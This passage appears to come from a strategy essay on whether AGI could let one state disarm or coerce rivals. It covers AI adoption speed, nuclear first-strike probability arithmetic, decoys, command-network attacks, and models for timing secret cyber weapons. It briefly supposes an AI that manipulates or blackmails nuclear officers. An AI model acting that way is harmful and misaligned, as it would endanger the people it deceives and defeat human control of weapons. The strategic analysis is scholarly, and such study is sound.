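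Armed forces also have to accept the technology. In Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China's armed forces adopt them faster. Graylin says that certifying a model for American national security work can take more than twelve months, and cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a model already twenty months old. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including the races to get AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

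The Pentagon's delay is a matter of policy, however, and a frightened government can change policy quickly. It would probably accept an uncertified model if it thought it was about to lose a war.

### If the value came only from use

Suppose all the strategic value of AI came from long and wide use. No single operation would then deliver much of the advantage. Holding the AI in reserve as a threat would achieve little, because a rival would have no reason to fear an idle model. An owner that held its AI back would lose the benefit, and a rival with a worse model would narrow the gap by using it.

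Sabotage would also achieve less, because destroying a data centre wouldn't undo thousands of changes in how people work. Horowitz thinks that unless a government were certain AGI would cancel out everything it had, it would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

Even if advantage comes only from long and wide use, AI could still give a country some means of threatening others. A country whose AI ran its neighbours' banks and hospitals could threaten to switch it off, much as a gas exporter can threaten to close a pipeline. But it could do this only if its neighbours already depended on its AI, and the threat would encourage them to find another supplier.

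Holding back can also be sensible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the marathon as a contest to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that kept AI out of its power grid for two years while engineers made it safe would lose two years of savings, but it might avoid a blackout that cost more.

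### Some products need hardly any adoption

Comparing AI to electricity is misleading because AI also makes finished things, some of which are useful almost immediately. A mathematical proof is complete once a person or a computer has checked it. Somebody has to install software, but it can then run on millions of existing machines within hours. Even if an AI designed a drug in an afternoon, chemists would have to make it, doctors would have to test it on patients for years, and regulators would have to approve it. A new aircraft needs test flights, a production line, trained crews and officers who know how to use it.

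Ukraine has shown how quickly software can improve a weapon an army already has. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says in the same interview with Schneider that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while the best pilots reach 70 to 75 percent. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, pilots hit more than 80 percent of the time after about thirty minutes of training. A pilot who used to need five drones for each hit would need little more than one.

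That is hard to reconcile with a lag of several decades. But it was possible because Ukraine already had the drones, the people to fly them and targets to attack every day when the AI arrived. An army without drones would have gained nothing from the same software.

Ding and Dafoe's own history includes a product that Britain used once to great effect. During the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. The cables and radio stations that made this possible had taken decades to spread, and Britain had needed a skilled organisation to exploit them, but the telegram had most of its effect within weeks.

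Electricity never became a death ray, but it did help to make nuclear weapons. Ding and Dafoe contrast the two, treating nuclear weapons as a narrow technology with few military applications. Yet the plants at Oak Ridge that enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb used enormous amounts of electric power.

The best candidates for a decisive act are therefore the products that need the least adoption. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, a cyber capability that disables an enemy's cyber capabilities, fits because it would run on the enemy's computers. A fleet of new bombers is a poor candidate, since the rival would probably have years to watch it being built.

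### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematics offers the clearest recent case of AI delivering results in a burst. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

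These results are correct without any factory having to change its layout, and they would remain correct if OpenAI switched the model off tomorrow. Electricity is different, because a town loses power as soon as it switches off its power station. An owner could run a model intensively for a month, stop, and keep everything it had produced. This counts against the strong version of the claim, that AI is valuable only while people keep using it.

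Supporters of diffusion can reply that solving a problem doesn't by itself give a country power. Most of these results will matter, if they matter at all, because other mathematicians build on them and perhaps one day an engineer finds a use for one. That will take people, universities and time. OpenAI also published the manuscripts, so anyone can use them, and a country with more mathematicians and engineers might get more out of them than the country that paid for the computing.

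The reply works well for most mathematics but less well for results with an immediate hostile use, such as a weakness in a widely used cipher. Even then, a government would need the computing power to exploit the weakness, intercepted messages, and analysts who could tell which ones were important. Large intelligence agencies put all of these in place decades ago, so a new result could be useful to them within days.

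The same goes for any institution already waiting for the answer. If a navy knows which calculation is holding up its new sonar, an AI that does the calculation saves it years. The delay depends on how much of the necessary equipment and organisation already exists, and a government planning for AGI can build much of it in advance.

### Could AI do the work of adoption?

A more basic difficulty for Ding's theory is that, if a shortage of skilled people is the main bottleneck, AGI is the one general-purpose technology that would relieve it. Past technologies spread slowly largely because they needed so many engineers, who take years to train. AGI, by definition, could do most of an engineer's intellectual work. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, an AI might study a company's procedures, write the software that connects its old systems, and teach the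 staff.

AI companies are the best place to look for this effect. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model, Claude, had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. More code isn't necessarily more progress, so the share of research and development that Claude leads may be a better measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that this share, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even if the true August figure was half as high, the increase took place within six months.

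The rest of the economy looks very different. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4 percent on average over the next three years.

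Official statistics are so far consistent with this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on national productivity still appeared small. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure that adjusts for people and machines working harder. By that measure, labour productivity grew 0.2 percent in a year.

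These figures fit Ding's theory, but they would probably look much the same at this stage if the theory were wrong about AI. Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the survey of executives, told Gao (2026) in an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. Many people expect generative AI to break this pattern. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its first five years end in late 2027. The executives were also mostly describing experience with much weaker models than today's.

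Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But they allow that adoption may be speeding up, citing evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

AI spreads unusually easily in AI laboratories because their product is software, their staff understand the tools, and they can often test the results automatically. A hospital has none of these advantages, and its managers have good reasons to be careful. AI can't make surgeons trust new procedures, even if it can write them in a minute.

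For a decisive lead, though, adoption in places like hospitals may not matter. A government that wanted one would need AI to spread only through a few laboratories, some military units and the factories that supply them. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people at its peak, a tiny share of the American workforce. Average adoption across an economy is a much better guide to future growth than to how fast a small, well-funded project could move.

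Such a project would still have to build things. Horowitz suggests that advanced AI might find new ways to detect submarines, for example with better ocean sensors. A model might design the sensors overnight, but people would then have to manufacture them, put them in the sea and maintain them, while the submarines' owner looked for ways to avoid detection.

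## Whether one blow could remove a rival's power to retaliate

An attacker that could find every submarine would still have countered only part of a large nuclear power's forces. To end the contest with one blow, it would have to prevent retaliation from all those forces at once, or be willing to lose some of its own cities.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let its owner remove a rival's power to retaliate. To do so, it would have to provide either a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before they can fire, or a near-perfect defence against whatever the rival launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained it at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They separately consider a third method, disabling the rival's command network so that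 nobody can order the surviving weapons to fire.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Like Kroenig, he treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, more like an auction, in which a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy points out, but they can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. Even if AI made them ten times richer, North Korea could still compete with them in taking risks.

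### An operation nobody can rehearse

A large nuclear power may keep its weapons in silos, on submarines, on bombers and on lorries that move around the countryside. The attacker has to destroy or disable all of them almost simultaneously, because any crew that learns what is happening may fire. Fearon thinks this would take thousands of uncertain steps, involving sensors, missiles, software and people, and that nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. He argues that something would go wrong, and that even AGI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run simulations, but these would depend on guesses about systems the rival keeps secret.

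An attacker could practise parts of the operation. A navy that followed a rival's submarines for a year would learn how often it lost them, and test flights show how often missiles hit. But the attacker would have to combine the parts for the first time in the real attack, perhaps against an enemy already on alert. Cyberattacks are harder to practise, because an attempt on the real command network might look like the start of a war.

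The defender can also make a disarming strike harder, often cheaply. It can build decoys, hang netting over roads and move its launchers at night. If it had 300 real launchers and 900 convincing fakes, an attacker with enough weapons for only half of the 1,200 targets would leave about 150 real launchers untouched. Commanders can make some choices at random, and Fearon notes that no AI could predict a coin flipped in a private room. They can also disconnect their systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

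Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where a hostile navy would have trouble following them. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

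### What 95 percent certainty would require

Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear targets and the attacker makes one attempt on each, with the same independent chance of success every time. The chance of disabling all of them is then the chance of success on one attempt raised to the 300th power.

| Success rate per target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
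| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

To be 95 percent sure of disabling everything, the attacker must fail no more than about once in 5,800 attempts. Even the best space rockets fail more often than that, and they don't have to find hidden targets.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the attacker gets a second chance. With two independent attempts on each target, each attempt needs to succeed only about 98.7 percent of the time. Missile defence could provide the second chance by shooting down missiles that survived the first strike. So a disarming strike is possible on this arithmetic, but its odds depend heavily on whether the failures are independent. If the first missile missed because the launcher had moved, a second missile aimed at the same place would miss too.

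Failures can also be shared across the whole arsenal. Suppose the attack has a 95 percent chance of success against each target, but either succeeds against all 300 or fails against all of them. On average 15 weapons still survive, but the chance that none survives is now 95 percent, compared with about one in five million when the attempts were independent. There is a 5 percent chance that all 300 survive.

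A command network can create this kind of dependence. If all 300 weapons needed an order sent through one network, an attacker that disabled the network could stop them all, at least for a while. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly. But people still have to send the launch order, and as far as the public knows, only the president can give it. Killing the president might delay retaliation until the crews knew who was in charge.

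Command networks have many backups. Lalwani puts the number of systems in the American network at more than 150, and a Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and deterrence puts it at more than 250. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks and the hardest to assess, since outsiders don't know what weaknesses exist. Even a successful attack would probably disable the network only temporarily. If the rival could restore it in six hours, the attacker would have that long to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government.

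States can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority downwards if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements make a decapitating attack less useful, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A state that merely seemed close to a disarming capability could make everyone, including itself, less safe by prompting its rivals to adopt them.

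The figure of 300 suits a large arsenal with many separate launchers. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally has only one or two of its four at sea, so an attacker would have far fewer targets to find but much less room for error with each. Winter-Levy says a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, though British boats carry fewer.

### Could enough computing power find everything?

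In his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Edward Geist goes further than Fearon, arguing that no computer, however advanced, could do the sensor fusion that a disarming strike would require. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many instruments into one picture of what is where. According to Fearon, who largely agrees with him, Geist bases this on results in theoretical computer science and thinks that even quantum computers might not help.

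If two satellites each photograph the same 20 similar lorries an hour apart, there are more than two billion billion ways to match the lorries in one picture to those in the other. Computers can match two pictures without trying every combination, but for three or more, no known method is both fast and exact in every case. An enemy can make the matching harder by adding decoys and moving its lorries about.

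Results of this kind usually concern guaranteed answers to the hardest cases. Computers often find good answers to problems they can't solve perfectly, and an attacker may not need a mobile launcher's exact location. Winter-Levy says AI could greatly shrink the area where the launcher might be, and the attacker could then bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons. That would take more warheads and probably kill many more people, but it wouldn't require a perfect solution to the matching problem. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard, but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

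Missing information is harder to overcome. If an underwater microphone recorded no trace of a submarine, no amount of computing can extract the submarine's position from the recording. Geist and Alvin Moon discuss the limits that physics and computational complexity place on computers in their 2025 RAND paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Better sensors could supply some of the missing information, so an attacker's ability to find submarines depends on how many sensors it can build and where it can put them, as well as on how capable its AI is.

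AI can also help the defender hide. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book describes his "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, adjusting their signatures as they go. The essay predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between hiding and finding without settling it. This is plausible if both sides have similar AI, but less reassuring for a state whose rival is far ahead.

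### The case that a large lead would be enough

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible mainly because of its cost. In Pimpale's view, watching the oceans and the countryside continuously, or putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, is physically possible but takes an enormous amount of engineering, and AI could do most of the intellectual part. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then build several of these systems at once, while its rival still paid the old prices for new silos and submarines.

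The Cold War offers some support. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States never came close to being able to destroy them all, but a submarine force that seems safe today might not be in twenty years. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably find submerged missile submarines could make a state less confident that it can retaliate.

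Cheap interceptors would matter most. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. The defender would have it if an interceptor cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys cost much less than missiles. A richer country might still win at equal prices by outspending its rival, though this is a smaller change than the example suggests.

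Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two companies that launch satellites. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, sales and legal work. If AI did all of this for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. But Pimpale argues that much of this cost is also intellectual work, including the research and testing that go into expensive components. One satellite instrument that can cost over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

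Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defence system covering the whole United States that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. If the cost fell tenfold, to $350 billion, the United States could afford the system and would be much better protected from North Korea. It would still need a far larger system before it could attack Russia safely.

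Pimpale also expects a disarming strike to become easier for a leader to contemplate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found in 2017 that modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Pimpale thinks an attack might therefore kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, though the leader would still have to believe that estimate.

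### How much retaliation would a leader risk?

A leader might not insist on destroying every weapon. An attack that destroyed 295 of a rival's 300 weapons would leave five. In the interview, Rodriguez finds it plausible that a government would see this as a very different decision. Many academics think that once a few weapons are likely to get through, further comparison is nearly meaningless. But the United States has long aimed to limit the damage if deterrence fails, on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty.

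Destroying 295 of 300 targets requires a success rate of about 98.3 percent, well below the rate needed to be nearly certain of destroying all 300. If missile defences then had a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the five remaining missiles, the attacker would still face a 41 percent chance of losing at least one city, and could lose more cities if each missile carried several warheads. Few leaders would accept that risk for world domination, but one who already expected to be attacked or subjugated might. Fearon therefore worries less about a planned attack in peacetime than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

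The leader would also have to trust the AI's estimate. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. Horowitz (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have said they won't let AI make key decisions about nuclear weapons. Using AI only to find targets might not break these promises, but a government reluctant to let AI decide whether to fire would probably also hesitate to rely on its list of targets, since it could lose several cities if the AI had missed some weapons.

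In Winter-Levy's account, a state's rivals become vulnerable for a time if AI improves its ability to attack faster than they can adapt. Rivals would notice a fleet of new satellites or thousands of interceptors long before the system was complete. They might not notice a breakthrough in cyberattack, or that American analysts had suddenly become much better at interpreting data they already collected. But better analysis doesn't stop missiles in flight, and neither does a cyberattack that lasts a few hours. The attacker would probably also need some of those satellites or interceptors, unless it was confident of destroying nearly all of its rival's weapons on the ground and at sea.

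Rivals are already reacting to lesser threats than a decisive superintelligent capability. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is expanding its arsenal, and President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its own. The United States is building the Golden Dome missile defence system. A rival's arsenal could grow while an attacker prepared to destroy it, so a plan for 300 targets might have to cover 600 by the time the attacker was ready.

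### Powers that would escape the argument

Fearon imagines a sceptic who answers every defence by giving the AI a new power, and compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If the AI can't get into an isolated command network, the sceptic might say that it could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run the network, or the country's leaders. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI with that power, and doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

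The ability to manipulate people reliably on a large scale would make most of the defences useless, because decoys and deep bunkers protect weapons from an enemy but not from their own crews. Fearon calls such an ability fanciful. He expects AI-made propaganda to produce more distrust and division, as he thinks social media has done, rather than obedience to whoever controls the AI. This is a guess about human psychology, and it has much less support than his case about submarines and missiles. Cruder manipulation, such as a fake order or the blackmail of one commander, is easier to imagine but wouldn't be enough. The attacker would have to influence nearly everyone able to launch a weapon, at about the same time, without any of them raising the alarm.

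### Riding out the first blow

In nuclear strategy, a force can ride out an attack if enough of it survives to respond afterwards. A government confident of this doesn't have to fire as soon as its radar shows incoming missiles, so it has time to check whether the warning is false. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that applies a similar idea to the whole transition to AGI. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry, and want the United States to be able to absorb whatever the first owner of AGI might do and still have good options.

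Much of this depends on a resilient AI industry, and Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes more fully how it could be protected. A government can hide important facilities, strengthen them, actively defend them and keep spare capacity elsewhere, but it has to pay for most of this in advance. An attacker can choose the weakest point, so protecting most of the system may achieve little if one part is exposed.

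By the same arithmetic as before, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of disabling each of 20 data centres would have only a 12 percent chance of disabling them all, if the attempts were independent. If all 20 depended on the same vulnerable software, the attacker might disable them all with one attack. Dispersing the data centres is therefore of limited use unless the government also removes the weaknesses they share.

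A surviving data centre is much less useful than a surviving submarine, though. One submarine can destroy enough cities to make an attack pointless, but a country left with one data centre out of 20 might fall hopelessly behind. To be resilient, a country has to preserve most of its AI industry, or at least the means to rebuild it quickly. Mazarr, whose proposal also relies on resilience, wants a country to keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

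Rideout is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to predict when AGI will arrive or who will build it first. The nuclear part is manageable if Fearon is right, since a state can keep adding submarines, decoys and backups. But if Pimpale is right, a state far behind in AI would eventually lose that contest because its countermeasures would cost more than the leader's weapons. It would then also need to narrow the gap in AI, and Frelinger and Mueller don't explain how a country already far behind could do so.

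### Targets that nuclear weapons don't protect

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others depend on an ally's promise or have no nuclear protection, and Fearon expects AGI to be useful against them. It could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help in a dispute with a nuclear state over land it didn't consider vital.

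Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about proxy wars, which nuclear powers generally fight without nuclear threats. They think a United States that lost the AGI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. So the winner might dominate much of the world without disarming a nuclear rival.

Companies and laboratories have even less protection. Yudkowsky's example of destroying every advanced chip is an attack on AI developers, and the attacker might not have to disable any warheads. China's missiles deter an invasion of China, but it is much less clear that they deter an anonymous cyberattack that ruins a Chinese company's models and kills nobody. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over the loss, possibly without being sure who was responsible, and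 the attacker might reasonably bet that it wouldn't. That bet would be much riskier if Chinese leaders thought that losing the AI race meant losing their country's independence, because they might then defend a data centre as they would defend Beijing.

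## Whether the capability survives being shown, used or kept waiting

A government that learns how an enemy tracks its submarines can make them quieter, and one that learns of a flaw in its command network can fix it. A capability that could disarm a rival this year might therefore fail next year simply because the rival has found out about it. An owner who wants to use the capability as a threat has to let the rival know it exists, which may help the rival defend against it.

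In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons, but keeps the machine secret, so it deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a harder problem. The Soviet leaders could have announced their machine and it would still have worked. A clandestine capability works only while the adversary doesn't know how it works, or that it exists, so its owner can't use it as a threat without risking the capability itself.

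### Conceal or reveal

In the 1960s, the US Navy successfully tracked Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond by building quieter ones. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union did build quieter submarines. According to Green and Long, the United States needed years to recover even part of its lost advantage.

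The secrecy had a political drawback, because Soviet leaders who thought their submarines were safe had less reason to be cautious in a crisis. If the United States had claimed without proof that it could find the submarines, Soviet leaders might have thought it was bluffing. Proof, such as a map of one submarine's recent voyage, would have shown Soviet engineers that they had something to fix.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something similar and the adversary might struggle to counter it. Their earlier article gives an example at each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. Nothing else could do the same job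 and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to keep the programme secret. But when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

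By this reasoning, a leader in AI should usually conceal a decisive weapon, at least if the weapon is software. The leader would have no substitute for it, and the rival might be able to repair its systems quickly. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the rival gives in because it can see what the leader could do. The plan would work better with a capability the rival can't easily counter even after studying it, such as thousands of cheap missile interceptors.

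Revealing a capability may also spread the technology behind it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this problem in reply to Green and Long, in a debate published as *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). A rival that can't counter a capability may still copy it, and so may countries that the demonstration wasn't meant for. The problem could be worse with AI, because a laboratory that knows a result is possible also knows where to direct its computing power.

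An owner can sometimes show what a capability does without showing how. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that they worked while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses one of these aircraft, the F-117, as a case study in revealing a capability for strategic advantage. The F-117 remained useful after the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988, and it was bombing Baghdad little more than two years later.

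Hiding the method helps only if the rival needs to know it to respond. A Soviet engineer who knew that stealth aircraft existed still had to invent a radar that could detect them. But if the owner of a code-breaking technique proved it by decrypting a message of the rival's choice, the rival could switch to a different cipher without knowing how the technique worked.

Secrecy also makes a weapon harder to use well. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon nobody practises with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants don't know what the most secret programmes can do. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust" because players have to trust that they exist and will work. A president deciding whether to rely on a secret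 AI-made weapon might similarly have to trust that it will work.

### When to use a weapon that may work only once

An owner that keeps its capability secret still has to decide when to use it. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, published a simple model of this decision for cyber weapons. Using one may alert the victim, who then repairs the weakness. But the victim may also repair the weakness by chance while the owner waits. The model needs six quantities:

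- *s*, the stakes, is how much the owner would gain by using the weapon now. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- *T*, the threshold, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.
- *S*, stealth, is the chance that the weapon will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
- *P*, persistence, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner doesn't.
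- *w*, the discount, is what a gain of 1 next period is worth today.
- *V* is the weapon's value to its owner, including future uses.

If G(T) is the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold, then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half covers periods when the owner uses the weapon, receives the gain, and keeps whatever chance remains of using it again. The second half covers periods when the owner waits, which brings no gain yet but gives a better chance of still having the weapon later.

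Using the weapon today is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. The best threshold is therefore w(P − S)V, the future value the owner expects to lose by using the weapon now. The owner should use it when s is at least that large.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, w is 0.95, and the weapon has only a 10 percent chance of surviving use. The chance that the stakes reach T is then 1 − T, and the average gain when they do is (1 + T)/2. With T set to w(P − S)V, the equation simplifies to V(1 − wS) = (1 + T²)/2, which gives these results:

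| Persistence | Best threshold | Value with the best threshold | Value if always used at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Faster decay favours early use. The owner should let about three opportunities in five go by if the weapon's persistence is 0.95, but only about one in five if it is 0.5. At 0.5, waiting adds just 5 percent to the weapon's value.

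Axelrod and Iliev also find that an owner should wait longer if a few rare events matter far more than the rest, and should use the weapon immediately if the stakes never change. People who want a leader in AI to strike at once tend to assume that no better moment will come, because its rivals are catching up. Someone who expects many quiet years and a small chance of a terrible crisis has more reason to want the leader to wait.

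### How well the model fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a program that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet probably had low persistence, because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws and a repair to one of them might have spoiled the attack. It also had good stealth and avoided detection for 17 months. Low persistence and good stealth are both reasons to use a weapon early. The attackers apparently did, though they probably delayed Iran by only about six months.

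In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, halted them, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted a valuable means of coercion on a minor dispute, because it could not use the same threat again.

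That judgement looks wrong now. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, while still refining about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Within about three months, the American government had lifted some of its own export restrictions as part of a deal to restore supplies. The weakness had been public for fifteen years, but repairing it meant paying for mines and refineries that couldn't compete with Chinese prices. In the model's terms, the threat had much better stealth than Axelrod and Iliev supposed. Exposure ruins a capability only if the victim can afford the repair and carries it out.

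In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model defines stakes too vaguely to measure, especially since politicians in a polarised country may see every situation as high-stakes. They also object that it treats each period's stakes as unrelated to the last and leaves out what the owner may lose when the victim finds out, such as the damage to German–American relations after Germany discovered the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. In the simplest version of their alternative, where gains and losses are constant or fade steadily, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never.

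For a decisive capability, the objection about unrelated stakes is probably the most serious. A successful decisive act would change everything that came after it, and a failed one might start a war. Axelrod and Iliev's equation is better suited to an intelligence agency choosing among many operations than to a government considering one blow that would end the contest. The equation still explains why a government that expects its weapon to stop working soon will be tempted to use it over something fairly minor.

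### How much a threat would have to achieve

Neither model includes any benefit to the owner from being feared, but a small addition to Axelrod and Iliev's equation shows roughly when a threat would be worth the loss of secrecy. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the weapon has a persistence of 0.95 while it is secret, but revealing it cuts this to 0.6 because the rival starts looking for the weakness. The owner never uses the weapon and gains *b* in each period that the threat lasts. The threat is then worth b/(1 − 0.95 × 0.6), or b/0.43, while the secret weapon is worth 0.76. Revealing the weapon is therefore better only if *b* is more than about 0.33. An attack in an average period would gain 0.5, so the threat has to gain about two-thirds as much as an average attack in every period it lasts.

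An owner willing to carry out the threat can gain less from it and still be better off revealing the capability. If the owner collected *b* in quiet periods but still attacked when the stakes were high enough, revealing would be better once *b* passed about 0.25.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the rival can respond. If revealing the weapon cut its persistence to 0.2, as it might for a software flaw that the rival could repair in weeks, a pure threat would have to yield about 0.62 per period, more than an average attack yields. If revealing it didn't change its persistence, the threat would have to yield only about 0.07. Missile submarines are close to the second case, because a government can announce that it has them without making them easier to find.

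### The cryptography findings of 2026

American officials faced a version of this choice in 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography still in use. VandeHei reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the matter since the summer and kept it secret for months. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement of 5 December that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They won't say exactly when they made the discoveries.

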